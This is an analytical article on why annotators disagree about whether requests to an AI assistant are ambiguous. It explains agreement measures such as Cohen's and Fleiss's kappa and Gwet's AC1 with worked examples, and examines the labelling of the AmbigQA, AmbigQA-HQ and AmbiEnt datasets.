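# When annotators disagree about whether a request is ambiguous

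## What is being judged when someone calls a request ambiguous?

A request to an AI assistant is ambiguous when it has more than one legitimate reading. A reading is an interpretation specific enough to determine what would count as a correct response. If a user writes "Move my dentist appointment to next Friday" on a Tuesday, some English speakers would take "next Friday" to mean the Friday three days away, and others the Friday of the following week. One sensible person could label the request ambiguous for that reason, while another could label it clear because to her the phrase has only ever meant the later date.

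Researchers ask people, called annotators, to label requests as ambiguous or not, then use the labels to train language models to ask a clarifying question when a request needs one. The annotators often disagree. How much that matters depends on what they disagree about, and "is this request ambiguous?" can mean at least three different things.

### One request, three judgments

An annotator could say which reading of the dentist request she would pick if she had to act on it. She could instead give an ambiguity judgment, which is about whether the request has more than one legitimate reading. Or she could judge the clarification need, which is about whether the assistant should ask before acting.

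Two people can agree on the most likely reading of a request but disagree about whether it is ambiguous, or the reverse. Suppose someone asks to move an appointment to "next Friday", and Ruth and Owen would both choose the later Friday. Ruth thinks that is what the phrase means, and that anyone who meant the nearer date would say "this Friday". Owen considers the request ambiguous because his sister uses the phrase the other way and he doesn't think she is making a mistake. Nadia agrees with Owen that both readings are legitimate, but she thinks the nearer Friday is more likely.

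Whether to ask is a further matter again. Owen wants the assistant to ask, since a dental appointment is hard to get back once the user has given it up. Nadia would have it look at the dentist's calendar first. If the surgery has no free slot on the nearer Friday, the assistant can act on only one of the two readings, and a question wastes the user's time. Both of them call the request ambiguous; they differ over what the assistant should do about it. Ruth might even join Owen in wanting a question, on the grounds that the phrase has one correct meaning but plenty of users get it wrong. (One could reply that a reading plenty of users have in mind is legitimate for that very reason. How much weight common usage deserves is something else annotators can differ on.)

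Tom is as certain as Ruth that "next Friday" has only one meaning, but he thinks it is the nearer date. If asked whether the request is ambiguous, both will say no. Their labels agree perfectly, even though they would carry out the request a week apart. This is awkward for a dataset because nobody could detect the different readings without also asking each annotator which one they had in mind.

When a form has a single box marked "ambiguous", annotators have to work out which judgment the researchers want. Nadia may leave the box empty because she wouldn't bother the user with a question, while Owen ticks it because he can see two readings. The form's design would be part of the reason they disagree.

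### From verdicts to training data

Clarification training teaches a language model when to ask a clarifying question and what to ask. In its simplest version, annotators label each training request "ambiguous" or "clear", and the model learns to ask a question when the label is "ambiguous" and to answer when it is "clear". Over many examples, the model learns which features of a request go with asking, and it then applies that pattern to requests no annotator has seen.

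Such a scheme normally gives each item a single gold label, which the dataset treats as correct. When annotators disagree, a majority vote can decide the label, or it can be decided by adjudication, in which a further annotator, an expert or a discussion settles the matter. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study that tracks harms from AI through social media commentary, used discussion. Two annotators labelled a sample of items independently and then resolved their differences by consensus, and the agreed labels served as the gold standard for evaluating the study's models.

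Suppose three annotators label the dentist request and two call it clear, so the gold label is "clear". The model learns to move the appointment without asking, just as firmly as it learns to answer "What is 15% of 80?", on which all three annotators presumably agreed. With three different annotators, it might have learned to ask. The gold label for a contested request, one that some annotators judge ambiguous and others do not, depends on whom the researchers happened to recruit. Either way, some users are poorly served, because they turn up at the dentist's on the wrong Friday or have to answer a question that seems silly to them.

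Adjudication also removes the evidence that a request was contested. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey of how researchers measure agreement, Artstein and Poesio warn that labels from annotators who discussed or voted on their decisions are useless for measuring whether other people would reproduce the labelling. Agreement has to be measured on independent verdicts before adjudication, and *Move Fast and Mend Things* does report its figures from before the consensus stage. Artstein and Poesio add that even good agreement cannot guarantee correct labels, since two observers may share the same prejudice. For example, Ruth and a second annotator with the same habits would agree on every "next Friday" in the dataset.

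### Raw agreement and kappa

The plainest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. Suppose Ruth and Owen each label the same 100 requests, with these (invented) results:

| | Owen: ambiguous | Owen: clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: ambiguous | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Ruth: clear | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 30 + 40 = 70 requests, so raw agreement is 0.70. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance. Two people choosing at random between two equally likely labels agree half the time, and with three labels they agree a third of the time. Chance agreement is much higher when one label dominates. Artstein and Poesio give the example of a label that fits 95% of items. Two annotators who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly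 worse than chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The formula is

κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

where Ao is the raw agreement and Ae is the agreement one would expect by chance. "Chance" here has a particular meaning. It is what would happen if each annotator kept their own overall habits but assigned labels without regard to what the request says. Ruth marks 40% of requests as ambiguous and Owen 50%, so by chance both would mark a request ambiguous 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% of the time, and both would mark it clear 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% of the time. That makes Ae = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. Of all the agreement beyond chance that was there to be had, Ruth and Owen achieved two fifths. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and a negative value is worse than chance.

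A scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, well known in medical research, puts 0.40 on the border between "fair" and "moderate". Computational linguists have tended to follow a stricter convention from content analysis, in which values above 0.8 count as reliable and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow only tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio describe the choice of an adequate level as "little more than a black art", which seems right.

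Cohen's kappa works for two annotators, and Fleiss's kappa handles more by comparing them in pairs. If five annotators split three to two over a request, they form ten pairs, of which four agree, so the request scores 0.4. The average of these scores over all requests replaces raw agreement in the formula. The chance term uses the pooled frequency of each label across all annotators, whereas Cohen's uses each annotator's own label frequencies. Strictly, this makes Fleiss's kappa an extension of an older coefficient, Scott's pi. Pooling would give 0.39 instead of 0.40 on the table above, and the difference is often tiny. But it matters somewhat for ambiguity, because one annotator may have a much lower threshold than another for seeing a second reading. Cohen's formula moves part of that difference into the chance term, where it no longer counts as disagreement. This is one reason Artstein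 and Poesio prefer pooled frequencies when the aim is to find out whether a labelling procedure would give the same results with different annotators.

### When nearly everything carries the same label

If Ruth and Owen both became reluctant to call anything ambiguous, they might each mark only 17 of the 100 requests as ambiguous, with 2 in common. Their raw agreement would still be 0.70. But two people who each say "clear" 83% of the time will agree about 72% of the time by chance, so kappa would drop from 0.40 to −0.06.

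This happens with real data. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), expert reviewers checking for hallucinations gave the same verdict on 74% of answers, yet Fleiss's kappa was negative. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports a kappa of exactly 0.000 for subsets in which one annotator chose the common label every time. Kappa has to be zero in that case because raw agreement is the same as the agreement expected by chance. If Owen marked every request clear, both would equal the share of requests that Ruth marked clear.

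Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) needed a large set of yes-or-no questions with only one legitimate reading for *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. After an automatic filter removed questions that looked ambiguous, two annotators independently checked 400 of the remaining ones. Both marked 390 questions clear and 3 ambiguous. The first annotator alone marked another 5 ambiguous, and the second alone marked the other 2. Raw agreement was 98.3% (393 of 400), and Cohen's kappa was 0.453.

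The gap arises because kappa compares the number of disagreements with the number expected by chance. Both annotators said "ambiguous" so rarely that chance would have produced disagreement on only about 12.8 of the 400 questions. They disagreed on 7. Kappa is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreements, so it is 1 − 7/12.8, or 0.453.

Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the low kappa to its known instability on lopsided data, and rely instead on Gwet's AC1, which was 0.982. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. Honda and Ohyama (2020) explain the reasoning in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Gwet assumed that annotators label some items at random, and defined chance agreement as the probability that two annotators agree while at least one of them is guessing. With two labels, a guess produces agreement half the time.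 How often annotators guess can't be determined from the data, so Gwet approximated it by 4π(1 − π), where π is the overall share of (in this case) "ambiguous" labels. This is 1 when the labels split evenly and close to 0 when nearly everyone uses the same label. The chance term is half of this, 2π(1 − π). For the 400 questions it is about 3%, compared with about 97% for Cohen's kappa.

AC1 and kappa are based on opposite interpretations of a lopsided dataset. With AC1, a long run of "clear" labels is treated as a sign that hardly anyone was guessing, while with kappa it is treated as what two annotators would produce if they weren't paying attention. The labels can't establish which interpretation is right, because an annotator who skims and marks everything clear leaves the same record as a careful one who found nothing to flag.

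AC1 can stay high when annotators disagree about a rare category, so a high value is no evidence that they can recognise it. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, by Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Raw agreement was 0.842, kappa 0.042 and AC1 0.881, but one evaluator put 4 trials in the "community" group, another put 6 and the third put none. On a second feature, the design of the trial, AC1 was 0.781, although Zec and colleagues remark that their evaluators lacked the expertise to tell the less common designs from the usual one. These results make it hard to accept their view that the question of which coefficient to use is settled in favour of AC1, and their suggestion that it might always be the right choice.

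Artstein and Poesio say a test of reliability should check for that ability when one label is very common, and they call the low value of kappa "justified". They also show that, when both the rare label and the disagreements are scarce, kappa comes close to the proportion of one annotator's rare-label items that the other annotator also gave that label. For the 400 questions, that proportion is 3 out of 8 for the first annotator's items and 3 out of 5 for the second's, and kappa lies between the two.

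*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cautions that AC1 and kappa measure different things, and that nobody should choose between them after seeing which is more flattering. The choice should depend on what the labels are for. Arcuschin and colleagues wanted to know whether many ambiguous questions had passed their filter, and for that purpose 390 joint verdicts of "clear" are reassuring whatever the kappa. Clarification training needs annotators who flag the same requests as ambiguous, since a model learns to ask from those requests. By that standard, joint verdicts on 3 of the 10 questions that either annotator flagged are poor, though ten questions that remained after filtering are very little evidence. If the second annotator had flagged one more of the five that only the first had flagged, kappa would have been 0.56.

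## What did AmbigQA's annotators agree and disagree about?

AmbigQA is a set of 14,042 questions on which a good deal of later research into ambiguity relies, and its annotators never saw a box marked "ambiguous". Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, asked them to look for answers instead. A question counts as ambiguous if the annotators found more than one answer to it and could rewrite the question to fit each. (Strictly, AmbigQA is the name of the task and AmbigNQ the name of the dataset, but many later papers use "AmbigQA" for both.)

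### Searching for every answer

AmbigQA's questions are real Google searches. They come from NQ-open, a version of Google's Natural Questions dataset that keeps only questions with short answers. Paid workers received a question and a search box that returned only Wikipedia pages. A worker acting as "generator" searched for every plausible answer. If she found several, she wrote a "disambiguation" for each answer, which is a version of the question that only that answer fits.

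One of the questions asks when the film *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out. The ambiguity becomes apparent only on reading the Wikipedia article, which gives two dates. The film premiered at the Odeon Leicester Square in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in British and American cinemas on 16 November. A generator who stopped reading at the first date would list one answer. Another might list both and rewrite the question twice, to ask separately about the premiere and the general release.

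Two generators worked separately on each question in the development and test portions, which researchers use to tune and evaluate models. A third worker, the validator, then reviewed both lists and could mark either as correct or incorrect, or combine the valid parts of both into a new one. Min and colleagues skipped this step if the lists matched exactly. Each training question had one generator and no validator.

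The procedure measures something slightly different from an ambiguity judgment. A generator who lists one answer may be convinced that the question has one reading, or she may have missed the paragraph with the other date, and her list would be the same either way. The questions also all have answers in an encyclopaedia, and none is an instruction to an assistant, so it is not very safe to infer that people who differ over film releases would differ as much over "Move my dentist appointment to next Friday".

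Min and colleagues made a special rule for questions whose answer depends on when someone asks them, such as when the new season of a television series starts. Generators were told to rewrite these for up to three recent events, so that each rewrite had a fixed answer. This kept the lists short, but a question could get three answers because of the rule, even if the generator didn't think the person asking could have meant three different things.

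### What an F1 of 60.8 measures

To compare two lists, Min and colleagues used an answer-level F1 score. Precision is the share of one annotator's answers that also appear on the other's list, and recall is the share of the other's answers that the first annotator found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose one annotator lists only 16 November and the other lists both 4 and 16 November. The first annotator's precision is 1, because her one answer is on the other list. Her recall is 0.5, because she listed one of the other annotator's two answers. F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. Scoring the second annotator against the first gives the same F1.

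The score treats some kinds of disagreement in a way that matters here:

| One annotator lists | The other lists | Do both find several answers, or both one? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November | 16 November, 4 November | No | 0.67 |
| 16 November, 4 November | 16 November, the DVD release | Yes | 0.50 |
| 16 November | 4 November | Yes | 0 |

The annotators in the top row have the highest score of the three pairs, even though they disagree about whether the question is ambiguous. Those in the bottom row agree that it has a single answer but score zero. They are in the same position as Ruth and Tom, who both called the dentist request clear but had different Fridays in mind. So a pair of annotators can have a low F1 even if they always agree about whether a question is ambiguous, and a fairly high F1 even if they never do.

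On the development questions, the generators' lists scored 60.8 when compared with each other, where 100 is a perfect match. The lists matched exactly in 37% of cases. In another 39%, they differed and the validator accepted both. In the remaining 24%, the validator edited or rejected a list.

Every exact match scores 100, so the other questions must average about 38, assuming that the 37%, like the F1, applies to the development questions. If one annotator had found a single extra date in every mismatch, as in the worked example, that average would be 67. Many of the differences must therefore have been larger. Some pairs of lists probably had nothing in common, though a few of these may have contained the same answer in two forms.

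The 39% is perhaps the most revealing figure, because these validators saw two different lists and accepted both. When one list was longer, they evidently didn't always regard the shorter one as a mistake. It is hard to tell whether such a validator thought the question was ambiguous, because the procedure allowed her to endorse both "one answer" and "several answers".

Min and colleagues also checked a sample of 50 validations themselves. Their average F1 with the workers was 89.0, and they conclude that people mostly agree on which answers are valid, even though the task is difficult and subjective. This is a reasonable reading, but the sample is small, and validators start with candidate answers that somebody else has found. Two people can more easily agree on which of those to keep than on answers they each have to find themselves.

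AmbigQA also reports 49.2% pairwise agreement among the original annotators of the test portion of its source data. This is a reminder that the questions were already difficult before anyone asked for several answers, but the figure can't be compared directly with the 60.8, which gives partial credit for overlapping lists.

### The yes-or-no verdict

None of these figures measures how often two generators agreed that a question had more than one answer. The paper prints no agreement figure for that verdict, and nobody seems to have calculated one since. What it does print is the share of questions with several answers in each portion of the data:

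| Portion | Questions | Annotators per question | Several answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10,036 | One generator | 47% |
| Development | 2,002 | Two generators, usually a validator | 51% |
| Test | 2,004 | Two generators, usually a validator | 56% |

The paper's claim that over half of the questions in NQ-open are ambiguous is based on these numbers. Min and colleagues presume that the training share is lower because a single worker misses answers that a second would have found. They attribute the gap between development and test to the construction of NQ-open, whose test portion contains a disproportionate number of difficult questions. Both explanations are plausible. The proportion of questions found to be ambiguous depends partly on how many people looked and on how hard the questions were to research.

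The table's answer counts also depend on which list Min and colleagues used. When a question had more than one accepted list, they counted the answers on the shortest. If a validator accepted a list with one release date and another with two, the question appears in the table as having one answer.

The data that Min and colleagues released contains every accepted list for each question, with each list tagged "single answer" or "multiple question-answer pairs". Counting the questions whose lists have different tags should be quick, but the count can cover only the 2,002 development questions. Training questions have only one list each, and Min and colleagues withhold the test answers so that nobody can train on them. The development files also contain only the lists that came out of validation, not the ones the generators first wrote.

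Published counts still give a rough range. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022), which collected paragraph-long answers to AmbigQA's ambiguous questions, reports that at least one annotator identified 7,207 of the 14,042 questions as ambiguous. The shares in the table, which use the shortest list, imply about 6,860 ambiguous questions. The difference is around 350 questions, or between 280 and 420 allowing for rounding. All of these should be development or test questions, since a training question can't have two lists that disagree. That would make 7% to 10% of the 4,006 development and test questions contested even after validation.

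The generators might have disagreed about whether there was more than one answer in all of the 24% of cases that validators changed, or in none of them. So they gave different verdicts on between 7% and 34% of the questions. About half the questions are ambiguous, which puts chance agreement near 50%, and kappa would then be between roughly 0.3 and 0.86. (The calculation assumes that Stelmakh and colleagues counted only accepted lists and that the 24% applies to the test questions too.) The published figures are consistent with a kappa of 0.86, which would satisfy even the strict convention in computational linguistics, and with one of 0.3, which would be poor by almost anyone's standard.

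Annotators who agree that a question is ambiguous may still disagree about its readings. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021), the report on a contest between question-answering systems, describes a question about the Super Bowl that all three human raters called ambiguous. Each gave a different verdict on whether "Pittsburgh Steelers" was a correct answer under one reading. Under another, two raters called "Tom Brady" definitely correct and none called it incorrect, although two coaches have more Super Bowl rings than he does. The organisers suggest that raters were applying their own idea of what the asker meant.

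The organisers also picked out the questions that no rater had called ambiguous and for which at least three of five reference annotations contained a valid short answer. These made up 51.5% of the set. The share that at least one rater called ambiguous could be well below the remaining 48.5%, because a question could be excluded solely for having too few valid reference answers.

### Going over the labels again

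Several later groups have re-examined AmbigQA's questions and disagreed with some of its labels. The number of labels they reject depends heavily on what they count as a separate reading.

Stelmakh and colleagues recruited annotators to write a single passage for each question that explained the ambiguity and connected all the answers. For 474 of the 6,790 questions (7%), the annotators questioned whether the disambiguations were valid. Stelmakh and colleagues dropped those questions, but noted that the annotators might have misunderstood in some cases. Nobody had asked the annotators to audit the labels, so 7% is best treated as the share of questions with problems that were hard to miss.

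A stricter definition has a much larger effect. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) call a question ambiguous only if it has valid answers that can't all be true under one interpretation. They treat two answers as belonging to the same interpretation if a single response could contain both without making either incorrect, irrelevant or misleading. AmbigQA marks "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" as ambiguous because annotators gave a peak, a state and a country. Lee and colleagues merge these answers because they describe the same place at different levels of detail. They also merge answers that form a list, such as the places where a film crew shot *Pirates of the Caribbean 2*, and answers that cover different aspects of one thing, such as the band and the vocalist for "Who sings A Crazy Little Thing Called Love?"

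They applied this to 2,000 AmbigQA questions, discarded 321 whose answers change over time, and kept 1,679. Of those, 206 changed from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 changed the other way. Their final totals imply that 605 of the 1,679 started as ambiguous, so about a third of those 605 lost the label, while about 1.4% of the 1,074 that started with a single answer gained it.

Most of the 206 changes don't necessarily mean that an AmbigQA worker made a mistake. Lee and colleagues apply a different definition, and they accept that the original suits its purpose of producing disambiguations with matching answers. They report good agreement between two of their team, who independently labelled 150 questions, matched on 88% and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. However, those 150 came from four sources and included 50 with visible defects like those in "what is the" or "iuuui", which are presumably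 much easier to classify than the bristlecone pine question. The kappa also measures agreement between two people who had worked on the same definition, which others might not accept.

### Six decisions from AmbigQA-HQ

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, separate the answers a question allows from those a particular model knows. They thought AmbigQA's lists of answers were too unreliable for this, so they built AmbigQA-HQ by hand. It has 100 questions, 96 selected from AmbigQA and four that they wrote themselves.

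Tang and colleagues included a question only if its original wording supported more than one answer. They excluded questions whose extra answers came from rewrites that changed what the question asked. They publish six examples with reasons, two included and four rejected, but no figure for how often separate people would make the same decisions. Several of the six could have gone the other way.

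AmbigQA includes the question "When did the Ottoman Empire take over Palestine?" Tang and colleagues say that "take over" can refer to either of two events. The Ottomans conquered Palestine in 1516, lost it to Egypt in the 1830s and recovered it in 1840. Someone could object that an unqualified "take over" means the original conquest, and that anybody asking about 1840 would have written "retake". Lee and colleagues' test also seems to count against calling the question ambiguous, because one reply can give both dates without making either false. Their rule for lists would probably classify it as a clear question with a two-part answer.

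"Is red bell pepper a fruit or vegetable?" is also included because the botanical and culinary classifications give different answers. Here too, the single sentence "It is a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook" covers everything. One could take this as two readings that fit into one reply, or as one reading whose answer has two parts. The person asking may well want that sentence, so even an annotator who sees two readings would have little reason to want a clarifying question.

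The rejection of "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" as ambiguous is hard to dispute. AmbigQA's two rewrites ask when the games began and where they began. The original asks for both, so the rewrites are parts of one request rather than alternative interpretations of it.

For "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" AmbigQA has rewrites that specify a release in 2017, in 2016 and in June 2014. Tang and colleagues reject this example because "latest" has one answer and the years change the question's scope. They are right about the rewrites, since someone who types the question in 2017 surely doesn't mean the version from 2014. The rewrites seem to come from the rule about time-dependent questions, which encouraged generators to supply several dated versions. But the question could be ambiguous in a way that no generator listed. When Apple has both a public version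 and a newer test version available, "latest" could refer to either. An annotator who thinks of test versions could reasonably call the question ambiguous and still agree that all of AmbigQA's rewrites are bad.

"Who has the highest number of likes on Instagram?" was rejected for the same reason, since its rewrites also differ only in the year. This rejection is easier to challenge, because the question could be about the person whose single post has the most likes or the person whose posts have the most likes in total. These may be different people on a given day, and a reply about one would not answer a question about the other.

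The last example is "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?", where AmbigQA distinguishes the first person from the first woman. Tang and colleagues argue that "first" has one answer and that "woman" changes the scope. They seem right if the question stands alone. In a conversation about women's skating, though, many people would assume it meant the first woman without noticing that they had assumed anything. It is also somewhat unclear what counts as landing a jump. Officials can disallow a jump after the event, so the first quad a skater landed may not be the first in the records.

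In the iPhone, Instagram and skating examples, the stated reason for rejection concerns the rewrites in AmbigQA. Bad rewrites are a good reason to discard the list, but they don't show that the question has only one reading. Tang and colleagues added missing readings to the questions they included. They may also have looked for missing readings of the questions they rejected, but their stated reasons don't indicate that they did.

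### Repairs, and what they did to the scores

Tang and colleagues also edited the answers to the questions they kept. For "When did 'The Haves and the Have Nots' start?", AmbigQA had dates for the television series, the stage play and three episodes from 2017. They removed the episodes. For "Who made the song 'Total Eclipse of the Heart'?", AmbigQA had six rewrites. Four had the answer Jim Steinman, who wrote and produced the song, and two had Bonnie Tyler, who recorded it. Tang and colleagues merged the six into two readings. They also corrected factual errors, such as the year the first *Texas Chainsaw Massacre* was filmed.

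The merging follows from how AmbigQA defines a disambiguation, which treats two rewrites as equivalent if they have the same answer, even when their words suggest different things. This makes scoring easier and fits the idea that a reading determines what counts as a correct response. It is still a choice, because an annotator who thinks that writing a song and producing it are different ways of "making" it would find three readings where AmbigQA-HQ has two.

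They then tested several language models on both sets. In the simplest test, the model gets one request to list every plausible answer, and an F1 score compares its list with the reference answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 68.48 on AmbigQA-HQ and 46.93 on 1,000 ambiguous questions from the original dataset. The reference answers here include only those that GPT-5.5 gives reliably when it receives the matching disambiguation, so missing knowledge doesn't lower its score. The gap was about the same for a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 59.40 and 38.28.

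The two GPT-5.5 scores differ by more than 21 points. With standard deviations of about 30 and 36 points across questions, that difference has a standard error of roughly 3 points, so it is too large to be explained by sampling chance. Tang and colleagues think it likely stems from annotation errors in the original dataset. If they are right, much of the model's apparent failure to identify a question's readings comes from errors in the dataset's list of readings.

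The comparison can't establish that, because the two scores come from different sets of questions. Tang and colleagues chose questions they judged genuinely ambiguous and then verified the answers. These questions are probably easier for a model too, since their readings are more distinct and their answers easier to find. Scoring GPT-5.5 twice on the 96 shared questions, once against AmbigQA's original answers and once against the corrected ones, would separate the effect of the selection from that of the corrections, but the paper doesn't include this test.

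Between the original set and AmbigQA-HQ, GPT-5.5's average precision rose from 54.91 to 79.15, while its recall rose only from 61.14 to 68.62. Most of the improvement in F1 therefore came from a larger share of its answers matching the reference. This could be because AmbigQA's workers had missed valid answers that the model listed and Tang and colleagues later added, or because the model made fewer mistakes on easier questions.

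The single-answer labels seem more reliable. GPT-5.5 was also asked for every plausible answer to 100 questions that AmbigQA treats as unambiguous, and its list exactly matched the reference for 84% of them. Lee and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They made 15 changes among 1,074 single-answer questions, although their narrow definition of ambiguity makes new ambiguous questions hard to find. By either group's standards, a model that learned from AmbigQA's labels when to ask a clarifying question would be more likely to ask an unnecessary question than to omit a necessary one.

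## Do people see several readings once these are pointed out?

AmbigQA's workers had to find a question's answers themselves. People might agree far more if they were shown the candidate readings and asked only whether each was possible. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment like this in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, but with statements rather than requests.

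The AmbiEnt dataset contains sentence pairs for a task called natural language inference. Someone reads one sentence (the premise), assumes it is true, and labels a second sentence (the hypothesis) "entailment" if it must be true, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either.

Most datasets of this kind allow one label per pair, but AmbiEnt allows several. In one pair, the premise is "John and Anna are married" and the hypothesis is that they are not a couple. The hypothesis is false if they are married to each other, but it could be true or false if the premise means only that each of them is married. The pair is therefore labelled both "contradiction" and "neutral", with a disambiguated premise for each label. Of AmbiEnt's 1,645 pairs, 35.2% have more than one label. Liu and colleagues ignore any ambiguity that leaves the label unchanged.

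The models that did badly on AmbiEnt, from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-4o in *Correct-Detect* (2025), are now out of date, but researchers still rely on AmbiEnt's labels. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) uses them to check whether a measure of uncertainty is higher for pairs with several readings.

### Where the labels came from

Liu and colleagues wrote 142 of the pairs themselves or took them from textbooks and older datasets. They generated the rest with InstructGPT, a language model, by prompting it with groups of similar pairs, each built around a pair on which two earlier annotators had disagreed. They then used a second model to pick out new pairs that might deserve more than one label. The material was therefore skewed towards ambiguity before anyone labelled it.

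Thirty-seven university linguistics students annotated 2,616 of these pairs. Two students worked on each pair and chose every label that applied. If they chose more than one, they wrote a disambiguation for each. Some of the authors then merged the two versions and could add readings that both students had missed.

The students threw out pairs they found offensive, clumsy or incoherent, which left 2,020, and the authors' review reduced these to 1,503. Some of the pairs the authors dropped involved vagueness, which they didn't count as ambiguity. For example, whether "He is six feet tall" entails "He is tall" depends on where one draws the line for tallness. They also dropped pairs that depended on the order in which someone said the two sentences. These exclusions are sensible in a study of linguistic ambiguity, but they remove items that people could still dispute after seeing every reading.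 Requests such as "keep the summary short" can have the same problem.

Four of the authors labelled the same 50 pairs to measure their own agreement. Fleiss's kappa was 0.65 for whether "entailment" applied, 0.62 for "contradiction" and 0.44 for "neutral". The last figure is probably the most relevant to ambiguity. "Neutral" is one of the two labels in 11 of the 15 ambiguous pairs in the paper's two tables of examples, so an annotator who doesn't think it applies would call the pair unambiguous. The four had developed the standards together over several weeks of video calls, so outsiders might well agree less. Like AmbigQA, the paper has no kappa for whether an item has one reading or several.

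### Nine workers and a December wedding

For the experiment, Liu and colleagues hired Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had already labelled inference data and passed a qualification test. Twenty-nine people took part, and nine reviewed each ambiguous pair.

One of the pairs has the same difficulty as the dentist request. It is March, and a couple plan to schedule their wedding for "next December". The hypothesis is that they plan to schedule it for next year.

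In the first step, nine workers saw the pair as it stood and had to choose one label. Three chose "entailment", four "contradiction" and two "neutral", so only 10 of the 36 possible pairs of workers agreed. "Neutral" fits neither reading, because the hypothesis is definitely true on one and definitely false on the other. Perhaps the two workers who chose it noticed both readings and meant that they couldn't tell.

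In the second step, workers saw the premise alone with three candidate interpretations in random order. Two were the real disambiguations, "December next year" and "the coming December". The third was a "distractor", which Liu and colleagues made by machine-translating the premise into Yoruba and back. Workers marked whether each candidate was a "possible interpretation" of the premise. Liu and colleagues told them that this was subjective and asked them to use their best judgment.

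In the third step, each candidate replaced the original premise, and workers again chose one label per pair. All nine chose "entailment" for "December next year", and all nine chose "contradiction" for "the coming December".

Across all the examples, Fleiss's kappa was 0.12 for the ambiguous originals and 0.67 for the disambiguated versions. If the three labels were equally common, two workers would have agreed about 41% of the time on the originals and 78% on the disambiguated versions. The improvement is large, but by the stricter convention 0.67 is barely high enough for tentative conclusions. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the rewrites. When the premise became "John and Anna are both married", two of the nine workers decided that John and Anna were definitely not a couple, presumably because people seldom say "both married" of a husband and wife.

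In the second step, workers accepted the true readings 96.7% of the time and the distractors 46.7% of the time. On average, 93.7% of the workers on an example accepted all of its true readings. The other 6.3%, roughly one worker for every two examples, still rejected a true reading after seeing it written out. Nearly all of the examples have two readings, and workers rejected each reading 3.3% of the time, so almost everyone in that 6.3% must have accepted one reading and rejected the other. Ruth, who thinks "next Friday" has a single correct meaning, might have done the same.

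Liu and colleagues conclude that one person can recognise several readings of a text, and that much of the apparent disagreement arises because the usual form makes annotators choose one. They argue that ambiguity can therefore be separated from annotators' subjectivity. On this view, a dataset should list a text's readings as well as how the votes split.

### Finding a reading and accepting one

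Liu and colleagues considered finding the readings difficult, so they gave that task to linguistics students instead of the workers. Even the students sometimes needed the researchers' help. The 96.7% therefore measures how often people accept a reading that a specialist has already found and written down for them.

People can readily accept a reading that's pointed out to them even if they were unlikely to think of it themselves. *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity* uses the term "perceived ambiguity" for cases where a listener actually arrives at more than one interpretation. It also notes that most sentences in task-oriented conversations have a clearly preferred interpretation. Readers who have a preferred interpretation have little reason to look for another.

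An older experiment gives some idea of how often people report a second reading without help. In *The Reliability of Anaphoric Annotation, Reconsidered* (Poesio and Artstein, 2005), 18 students annotated a conversation about moving railway cars, in which one speaker tells the other what a train should do. The students linked each noun phrase to whatever it referred back to, and were told to add a second link if the reference was ambiguous.

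The 18 students seldom marked a phrase as ambiguous. At least one student did so for 15 of the 72 phrases in the first half of the conversation, and for 8 of 76 in the second half. The 15 phrases from the first half received 55 such markings, so on average fewer than four students marked each one. Even this average is probably too high, because ten of the markings were on references to earlier stretches of the conversation, where students often used several links to show that more than one turn had contributed to a plan.

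A student who added no second link may have seen the other reading and dismissed it, or may not have bothered to mark it. Some of the ambiguities also made little practical difference. In one passage, a boxcar has a bad wheel, and a speaker says "they're gonna start fixing that at midnight". Poesio and Artstein can't tell whether "that" refers to the wheel or the boxcar. But fixing the wheel is a way of fixing the boxcar, so a listener could follow the whole plan without noticing the ambiguity.

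In AmbigQA, too, people agreed much more when checking answers than when searching for them. None of these studies had the same people first look for readings of a text and then judge the ones they had missed, which would be the cleanest way to measure the gap.

If the gap is as large for requests, the share that annotators mark as ambiguous will depend heavily on whether the form shows them the possible readings. An annotator who has only ever used "next Friday" for the later date might say no when asked whether "Move my dentist appointment to next Friday" is ambiguous, but accept both dates when shown them. Her unprompted answer doesn't establish that the request is clear. The user may have meant the nearer Friday and been just as unaware of the other reading.

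### How much acceptance proves

Accepting a reading as "possible" is also a fairly weak commitment. Ruth could agree that "next Friday" possibly means the nearer date, because people do misuse the phrase, and still insist that the request has one legitimate reading. The workers also judged the ambiguous sentence without the sentence that came with it. An isolated sentence can often mean things that nobody would take it to mean in a conversation.

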